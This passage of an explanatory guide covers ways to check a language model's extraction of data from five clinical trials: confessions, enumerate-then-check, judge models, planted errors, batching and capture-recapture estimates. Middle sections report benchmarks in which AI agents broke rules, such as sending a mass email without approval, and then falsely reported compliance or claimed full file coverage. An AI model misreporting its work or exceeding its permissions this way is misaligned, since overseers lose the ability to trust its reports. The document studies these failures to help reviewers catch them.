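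The confession starts with the model's own list of its instructions. If the model missed the request for funding sources, that request may also be missing from the list, in which case the confession will mistakenly report full compliance. Even if the list includes the request, the model will probably mark the funding cell as complete if it overlooked the manufacturer in Study D's funding statement.

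A second check can still find something new, as when the model counted the words in the chef's first sentence, but it has to be directed at something specific. Barak and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that a model might confess honestly to the questions people ask but "not to questions we did not know to ask for."

The reviewer can partly solve the problem by supplying the list of twenty cells instead of letting the model write it. The model then checks its own work against that list, which makes the confession a form of enumerate-then-check. This should help with skipped cells, but not with a second funder that the model never detected. OpenAI's experiments didn't test this variant.

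### Whether training rewards plausible admissions

Critics of the method object that if the grader misses a serious fault in an answer, a confession that lists only trivial ones will look complete and score well. Training could then teach the model to make plausible admissions instead of full ones.

Honesty could even lower the model's score. Suppose the grader would notice a hidden fault 1% of the time, but would misunderstand a true and complicated admission 5% of the time and mark it as inaccurate. If the penalty is the same in both cases, the model scores higher on average by not reporting the fault.

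Barak and colleagues reply that telling the truth is the easiest way to earn the reward. They assume only that an admission with evidence is easier to produce and check than a convincing lie, not that the grader is impossible to fool. They also argue that more blatant misbehaviour is easier to prove.

The word-count experiment supports the reply for faults that anyone can verify once they know where to look. Many omissions are like this. For example, "I left out Study D's second funder" takes a minute to check. The reply is weaker when the confession omits the fault, because the grader then has to search the whole answer for it, which judges do badly. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept that used little compute and data, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger in longer training.

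### What agents report after breaking a rule

Most models don't write a separate confession, so the user has only the final message. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 open-weight models office tasks that they couldn't complete without breaking a rule, such as releasing a payment that still needed a signature. A Claude model then sorted the final reports from 178 runs in which the agent had broken the rule.

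| Content of the final report | Reports |
|---|---|
| A false statement that the agent followed the rule | 60 (34%) |
| The action, but not that it broke a rule | 49 (28%) |
| The violation, with a justification | 43 (24%) |
| The violation, without a justification | 24 (13%) |
| No mention of the violation | 2 (1%) |

In one run, gpt-oss-120b sent a public status update to 6,412 email subscribers without the required approval. Its final report listed the update as a draft awaiting approval.

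Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 runs and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19, while Qwen 3.8 27B never did so in ten runs. The models that broke rules most often also tended to disclose violations least.

Forgetting the rule explains few of these reports. Where the rule was in an internal document, the agent had written it down before acting in 89% of the judged runs. Some false reports may still be honest mistakes, because agents sometimes broke a rule by accident or confused one item with another. The percentages don't estimate how often agents misreport in general, because the sample included only runs in which the agent broke the rule after the software told it to keep going but didn't break it without that instruction. The study tested no commercial models.

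### Reviews that skip files

*OverclaimBench* is a closer match to the grid. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 12 models. Each agent had to review every file in a collection, such as a set of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service, and report how it had scoped its review. All the files fitted in the model's context window. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it.

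By this lenient standard, 67.9% of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete. Only 19.6% of the incomplete reviews disclosed the gap, while 27.5% didn't mention it and 52.8% claimed to be complete. The table shows five of the commercial models.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed full coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 41% | 0% | 59% |
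| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 5% | 37% | 58% |

Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap in coverage missed even more (77%), but the admission warned their users.

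Splitting the work among subagents didn't make the models' reports more honest. When six of the models had to delegate, more reviews covered every file, but 83–100% of the incomplete ones were still misleading. A reviewer who gives each of the five trials to a separate agent may therefore fill in more of the grid without getting a more reliable account of what is missing.

The researchers designed the collections to demand thorough reading, because simpler ones didn't reliably cause the problem. Five short trials would probably cause the problem less. But telling agents to describe the scope of their review evidently wasn't enough to make most of them admit that they had skipped something.

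Agents do better when they run into an obvious problem. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 44 model versions programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification. A keyword search of the final reports found that Claude Opus 5 mentioned the conflict every time, GPT-6.1 Sol 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 never. The search missed some disclosures that used other words, so the lower figures are probably too low.

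Claude Opus 5 disclosed every contradictory test but only 41% of its incomplete reviews. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a model is more likely to notice a failing test than a file it never opened. If so, the reviewer can expect a model to report a conflict between two papers more reliably than it reports skipping the last pages of one.

### Measurements in system cards

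Developers describe a new model's abilities and safety tests in a system card. Several cards from 2026 cover honesty about unfinished work. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic measures "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours OpenAI found in coding work. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them.

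One of Anthropic's tests measures how honestly a model summarises coding work. Digital Applied (2026), a firm that reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, reports that 4.6% of the new model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Claude Fable 5 did much worse on OverclaimBench, where about 75% of its incomplete reviews were misleading. This is compatible with the 4.6% figure, which concerns summaries of coding work, whereas the 75% concerns files the agent never opened. But a reviewer who saw only the 4.6% would trust the model's account of its coverage far too much.

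### Comparing the report with the record

Agents that work with files leave a record of what they opened, changed and ran, so anyone can check their reports against it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions this way and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them.

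They also studied 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. The most common type, with 110 claims, was overstated completeness. In one case, the agent reported "All changes are in place" after updating one form, although the controls for adding and editing entries on the same page still worked the old way. Such cases show that a direct challenge can produce an honest correction, but not how often it does, because the researchers selected cases in which the agent had admitted the problem.

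A model can also compare the report with the record. When Yang and colleagues just asked GPT-6 Astra whether there were any false or unsupported claims, it found 60% of them. When they guided it through the kinds of error they had identified, such as crediting work to the wrong file or treating a passed test as proof that everything works, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

If the reviewer's model opens the five papers itself, the record will show whether it opened all of them and how far it read. If the reviewer pastes the papers into a chat, there is no such record, so the reviewer can test the model's claim that it read Study D in full only against the paper.

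## Combining the checks on one analysis

Each check described so far misses errors that another one finds, so the reviewer needs to run several on the same grid. The checks are easier to combine if the reviewer decides what a complete answer contains before the model writes one. A reviewer who reads the model's answer first can easily accept "a heart charity" as a complete entry for Study D.

### From the prompt to the answer

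The reviewer lists the twenty cells and defines what each question requires.

| Question | A complete cell contains |
|---|---|
| Sample size | The number of patients enrolled, not the number screened or the number who finished |
| Main effect | The extra fall in blood pressure compared with the control group, in mmHg |
| Risk of bias | "Low", "some concerns", "high" or "not enough detail to judge", with the flaw that decided it |
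| Funding source | Every funder the paper names, or "not stated in the paper" |

The prompt includes these definitions and an instruction to quote the exact passage behind each entry. It also allows the answers "not stated" and "not enough detail" because a model may invent an answer if it cannot report that information is missing.

Suppose the model fills all twenty cells and gets seventeen right. These are the other three:

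| Cell | Model's entry | Passage supplied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study D, funding | A heart charity | "a heart charity funded this trial" | Omission: the sentence in the paper begins "The manufacturer and" |
| Study C, funding | The authors' university | The address under the authors' names | Unflagged inference: an address is not a funding statement |
| Study E, risk of bias | Some concerns: patients and doctors knew who received the drug | "This was an open-label trial." | Change of standard: Study B has the same flaw and a rating of "high" |

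All three passages occur word for word in the papers, so a program that searches for them finds nothing wrong.

### Which check catches which error

The reviewer runs four checks, starting with the cheapest.

| Check | Study D's missing funder | Study C's inferred funder | Study E's softer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program counts the cells and tests for permitted values | Passes | Passes | Passes |
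| A model lists the key facts in each paper, then looks for each one in the answer | Caught | Passes, because the paper has no funding fact to list | Passes, because the answer mentions the flaw |
| A judge tests each claim against the paper | Passes, because a heart charity did help fund the trial | Caught | Passes, because the flaw is real |
| The reviewer compares ratings and reasons down the column | Passes | Passes | Caught |

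The count would have caught a skipped cell and takes almost no effort, so it is worth running first even though it catches none of these errors. A program can also help with the last check if the model picks the deciding flaw from a fixed list, because the program then only has to find trials with the same flaw and different ratings. A match is a reason to look at both papers, since one trial may have a second flaw that justifies the difference.

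The reviewer should correct the cells before relying on the final comparison. With the wrong rating, Study E appears to be a fairly sound trial that found a large fall of 7.0 mmHg. Once its rating is corrected to "high", the two trials with the largest effects are both at high risk of bias, and the two low-risk trials found falls of 5.2 and 6.1 mmHg. The comparison therefore has to be rewritten, even if nobody found an error in its wording.

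### Planting errors to test the checker

A real check will miss some errors the table marks as caught. The reviewer can find out how many by planting known errors in a correct grid and running the check on it.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) had a model check a table of data that people had extracted for a scoping review (a broad survey of the literature). The model accepted nine of ten wrong publication dates. It also failed to notice that the researchers had swapped two columns and moved entries to the wrong sources, which put wrong data in 40 cells. For these cells, it cited pages that the data supposedly came from. A page number from a checker therefore doesn't prove that it compared the cell with the page.

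This result is older, but the test is easy to repeat with a current model. Swapped rows are particularly good errors to plant because every value remains plausible and appears somewhere in the five papers.

Planting a few errors gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a check finds. A check that finds 37% of errors would find three out of three planted errors about one time in twenty. Finding ten out of ten is stronger evidence, since a check would have to find about 74% of errors to have the same chance of finding all ten.

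The checker should answer a separate question about each cell, because it may stop early if asked to list every error. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) asked models to find all the security flaws in a computer file. In C files, Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from 2024, found 91% of the flaws when each file had one and 44% when each had five.

### One call, one per study or one per cell

The reviewer can request the whole grid in one call, or use a separate call for each study or each cell. The table compares the token use of these three options, assuming 8,000 tokens per paper and 600 for the instructions. The last two options need an extra call for the comparison, which receives the finished grid of about 2,000 tokens.

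| Arrangement | Input tokens | Missing from each call | Main risk to consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call for everything | 40,600 | Nothing | One study's rating affects the next |
| One call per study | 45,600 | The other four studies | Calls interpret a question differently |
| One call per cell | 174,600 | The other studies and the other three answers | Calls interpret a question differently, with more calls to disagree |

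One call per study costs about 12% more than a single call, because each paper still goes to the model once. One call per cell costs over four times as much, because each paper goes to the model four times.

Splitting is relatively more expensive for short texts. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models classify 3,962 tweets on up to four questions. Putting 25 tweets and all four questions in each call would cut the cost by over 80% compared with one tweet and one question per call. Most of the saving comes from not repeating the instructions, which are much longer than a tweet. In the grid, the papers are much longer than the instructions, so repeating the instructions less often would save little.

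Moderate batching barely reduced accuracy. Six of the eight models stayed within two percentage points of their one-at-a-time accuracy in batches of up to 100 tweets. Asking up to ten questions together lowered accuracy by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test. With 25 questions, the other seven models lost 1.6 to 6.1 points.

The models did as well on a control prompt with four questions, lengthened with background text to match the 25-question prompt, as on the short four-question prompt. The loss therefore came from the number of questions, not the length of the prompt. Four questions about one study should be well within the safe range, though a tweet is a far easier text than a trial report. These accuracies are also averages, and Hida and colleagues found that many decisions can change even when the average stays similar.

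### Scores that depend on the arrangement

Camuffo and colleagues compared joint and separate questions more directly. They had models score one business plan out of 100 on ten criteria, such as its team and its finances. They did this 30 times with all the criteria in one prompt and 30 times with a separate prompt for each criterion. GPT-5's scores differed significantly between the two arrangements on eight of the ten criteria, by up to 9.6 points. A reviewer should therefore ask about all five trials the same way, though the experiment doesn't show which way is better, because nobody knows the right scores for the plan.

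One reason to ask questions separately is the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the ratings on others. Camuffo and colleagues produced a similar effect by telling a model that a famous investor backed one of two business plans, which shifted its preference by 12 to 13 percentage points compared with the same endorsement from an unknown person. A reputable funder might similarly improve a trial's risk-of-bias rating, and asking about bias in a separate call wouldn't prevent this unless the reviewer also hid the funder.

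Judging one item at a time isn't always more accurate either. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had four models screen 790 abstracts for a medical review in batches of different sizes, with ten runs of each. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 85% of the relevant records when it judged abstracts one at a time and 98% in batches of 200. GPT-5 found 95% one at a time and 97% to 99% in batches. Models could still find fewer relevant records in very large batches, as GPT-5 mini did when it found 88% in batches of 200 but only 48% in batches of 400.

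Single calls may have done worse partly because of the prompt. Many of the relevant records were further publications from the same trials, and the prompt required the models to include any record from a study they had already included. A model that saw only one abstract couldn't apply that rule.

### Where splitting hurts

The grid has similar problems. The final comparison needs all five studies, and so does anything that links them. If Study E's paper quotes Study B's result, the output of a call that receives only Study E may not make clear that the figure comes from another trial in the grid.

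Separate calls can also interpret the same question differently. Study C enrolled 96 patients, of whom 19 dropped out. One call might give its sample size as 77, the number who finished, while another gives Study A's as 412, the number enrolled. Both figures are in the papers, so a check against the sources would pass them. The definition of sample size in the reviewer's list prevents this inconsistency, but the reviewer won't foresee every ambiguity.

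For five long papers, one call per study seems the best choice. It costs little more than a single call and keeps one study's rating from affecting another's. The comparison call should receive the supporting passages as well as the entries. The reviewer can use single-cell calls only for checking. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) points out that judging each criterion separately multiplies the number of requests but raises the cost far less.

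Separate calls are most likely to diverge in the risk-of-bias column. An extra call could rate all five trials together, given only the flaws found in each and not the trial names or funders. This brings back the risk that neighbouring ratings affect one another, but reordering five short descriptions and running the call again takes little compute. None of these experiments tested this arrangement.

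### How much answers vary anyway

When a cell changes under a new arrangement, the arrangement may not be the cause, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had seven models extract calcium-binding measurements from 18 papers, five times each. Of the extracted values, 76.4% were right every time, 4.4% were wrong every time, and 19.2% were right in some runs and wrong in others. For the three best models, 87.7% of values were right in all five runs.

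The study recommends at least five runs and a majority vote. Voting will correct many of the unstable values but none of the 4.4%, and it won't remove drift that pushes most runs in the same direction.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee identical answers. Camuffo and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same choice between two business plans 100 times. The probability it assigned to one of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.92, and the range persisted at a temperature of zero. They attribute this to the hardware and rounding in the calculations.

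### Rating a study alone

To separate drift from ordinary variation, the reviewer has to repeat both arrangements. Suppose the model rates Study E "high" in nine of ten runs when it rates the study alone, but in three of ten runs of the full grid. If the arrangement made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 2% of the time, so drift is the more likely explanation. If the full grid had produced seven "high" ratings instead, a gap at least that large would occur by chance 58% of the time.

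The reviewer can also calculate how much of the disagreement is ordinary variation. Let *a* be the share of "high" ratings when the study is alone and *b* the share in the full grid. One run of each kind will disagree with probability *a*(1 − *b*) + *b*(1 − *a*). Two runs of the same kind will disagree with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*) or 2*b*(1 − *b*), and the average of these is the ordinary variation. Subtracting it leaves the disagreement due to the arrangement:

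$$\big[a(1-b)+b(1-a)\big]-\big[a(1-a)+b(1-b)\big]=(a-b)^2$$

For Study E, *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3. A single run of each kind would disagree 66% of the time, with 30 percentage points due to ordinary variation and 36 due to the arrangement. Small samples inflate the estimate of the arrangement's effect a little. With ten runs of each kind and no drift, that estimate would still average up to five points.

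A reviewer who tests many cells this way should expect some false alarms. If twenty cells have no drift and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tests will flag one cell on average.

### Changing the order and repeating studies

The test above shows whether the rest of the grid affects a rating, but not how. Reversing the order of the studies helps show whether position matters. If E gets "some concerns" when it comes last and "high" when it comes first, its place in the sequence or the ratings before it probably affected the result. Reversal leaves study C in the middle, so the reviewer should add at least one random order. Each order needs several runs for the same reason as before.

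The order of the questions needs a separate test. When Camuffo and colleagues rearranged the ten criteria in the joint prompt, GPT-5's scores changed significantly on five of them, by up to 4.5 points.

Hidden repeats test whether the model applies the same standard throughout a long job. The reviewer gives the model a study it has already rated, under another name, and compares the two ratings. Within a single call, the model may copy its earlier rating, so agreement means little. The repeat should therefore go in a later call, or have its names and a few irrelevant details changed. Disagreement is informative even within a single call, if it is larger than the usual variation between runs.

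For projects that last months, Camuffo and colleagues also recommend keeping a fixed set of items and rerunning it whenever the model version changes. The same model name can refer to different software later.

These tests are probably not worthwhile for a single grid of five studies. Ten runs of the full grid and ten of each study alone would use about 836,000 input tokens, roughly twenty times as many as the original analysis, and a person could compare five risk-of-bias ratings in a few minutes. The tests make more sense for a job with fifty or five hundred studies, where the reviewer can test a sample. If the sample shows drift, Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item or, where that costs too much, mixing items likely to get "yes" with items likely to get "no".

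### What a passed check means

An answer that passes a check can still contain the error that the check looks for. How likely this is depends on how common the error was to begin with. Let *π* be the share of answers with an omission, *d* the share of those that the check flags, and *f* its false alarm rate:

$$P(\text{omission}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

$$P(\text{omission}\mid\text{no flag})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

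The single enumerate-then-check prompt in Fox and colleagues' study flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of intact ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers have an omission. At those rates, the check would flag about 111 of the 300 and about 43 of the 700 intact answers, so about 72% of the flags would be right. Of the 846 answers without a flag, 189, or about 22%, would still have an omission.

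So the check would reduce the reviewer's doubt about an unflagged answer only from 30% to 22%. The table shows the same calculation for other starting points and for the version with separate calls, whose rates were 24.6% and 2.7%.

| Answers with an omission | Single prompt: flags that are right | Single prompt: unflagged answers with an omission | Separate calls: flags that are right | Separate calls: unflagged answers with an omission |
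|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 7% | 50% | 8% |
| 30% | 72% | 22% | 80% | 25% |
| 50% | 86% | 40% | 90% | 44% |

The starting percentages are invented and the detection rates come from medical notes, so the reviewer should replace both with figures from planted errors and hand-checked grids. A flag is usually more informative than a pass, so these checks are better for deciding what to reread first than for declaring an answer complete.

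### Why a second judge adds less than it seems

A second check would help more if it were independent of the first. With the same rates and a 30% chance of an omission before any checks, an answer that passed two independent checks would have an omission about 16% of the time. If the second check always gave the same result as the first, the chance would stay at 22%, as it was after one check.

Model judges fall between these extremes because they tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A verdict counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 people. If *k* is the number of judges and *φ̄* the average correlation between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

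$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 2.18. When all nine agreed, they matched the human majority 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of similar accuracy. The whole panel did no better than its best member, except by 0.2 points on one of the three sets of sentences.

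Kohli's models date from 2024 and 2025. People also often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But Rao and Callison-Burch found the same tendency in judges from 2026. On the items that two classifier-like judging models got wrong with the most confidence, over 85% of the verdicts from ordinary model judges repeated the error. If the mistakes were independent, about half would have matched.

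Checks for different kinds of error should overlap less in what they find. In the worked example, the list of facts exposed Study D's missing funder, and the test of each claim exposed Study C's invented one. Running either check twice would have left the error found by the other in the grid.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Two reviewers who check the same work separately can estimate how many errors both of them missed. The method, capture–recapture, comes from biology, where researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and count how many marked ones appear in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, software engineers began using it in 1992 to estimate how many faults remained after an inspection.

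Suppose the job has grown to fifty studies and 200 cells. One reviewer finds eight errors and another finds six, including four that the first reviewer also found.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 4 | 4 |
| First reviewer missed it | 2 | Unknown |

The second reviewer found four of the first reviewer's eight errors, or half. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, the six they found imply a total of about 12. In general, if the reviewers find *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> errors and share *m*, the estimate is

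$$\hat{N}=\frac{n_1 n_2}{m}=\frac{8\times 6}{4}=12$$

Together they found ten different errors, so about two remain. The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. If they had shared three errors, the estimated total would have been 16, and with five it would have been 9.6.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, compared six versions of the method in a simulation. The best was Chapman's, which corrects a bias in small samples:

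$$\hat{N}=\frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1}-1=\frac{9\times 7}{5}-1=11.6$$

It was fairly good at deciding whether a document needed another inspection, which is easier than estimating the exact number of faults. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) used data from real inspections in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, and their results were less encouraging. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the versions was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low.

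### Why two runs of one model give too low an estimate

The formula assumes that an error found by one reviewer is no more or less likely than any other error to be found by the second. Two runs of one model break this assumption because they tend to find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones. This makes the overlap *m* too large, and because *m* is in the denominator, the estimate is too small.

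Suppose a set of grids has 20 errors. Ten are easy, and each of two runs finds eight of them. The other ten are omissions of a second funder, which neither run finds. If the runs are otherwise independent, about 6.4 errors will appear in both. The estimated total will then be 8 × 8 / 6.4, or ten, which leaves out every error that the model can't find.

Different models have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and compared which ones six AI reviewing systems found. Correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. A single model call and an agent with tools shared the same prompt and had a correlation of 0.48, so changing the prompt may be as important as changing the software.

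If two reviewers each find half of the errors and their findings have a correlation of *r*, they will share *N*(1 + *r*)/4 errors on average. The estimate then comes to roughly

$$\hat{N}\approx\frac{N}{1+r}$$

If there were 20 real errors, correlations of 0.2 and 0.54 would give estimates of about 17 and 13. A correlation of 0.8, which might be closer to the correlation between two runs of one model, would give 11. Together, the two runs would also have found 11 different errors, so the reviewer would conclude that no errors were left when nine remained.

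A person and a model are probably a better pair. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and AI systems flagged largely different paragraphs of the same papers. But a small overlap can also make the estimate too high. If one reviewer concentrates on funding and the other on risk of bias, they will find few of the same errors even if both are thorough, so both need to check every cell against the same definitions.

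The reviewer should check every reported error against the papers before counting it, because false alarms also distort the estimate. Recording errors by cell helps, so that "manufacturer missing" and "funding incomplete" for Study D count as one shared error. If the estimate is clearly higher than the number of errors already found, the grid needs another check. An estimate equal to that number is weak evidence that no other errors remain, especially when both reviewers were models.
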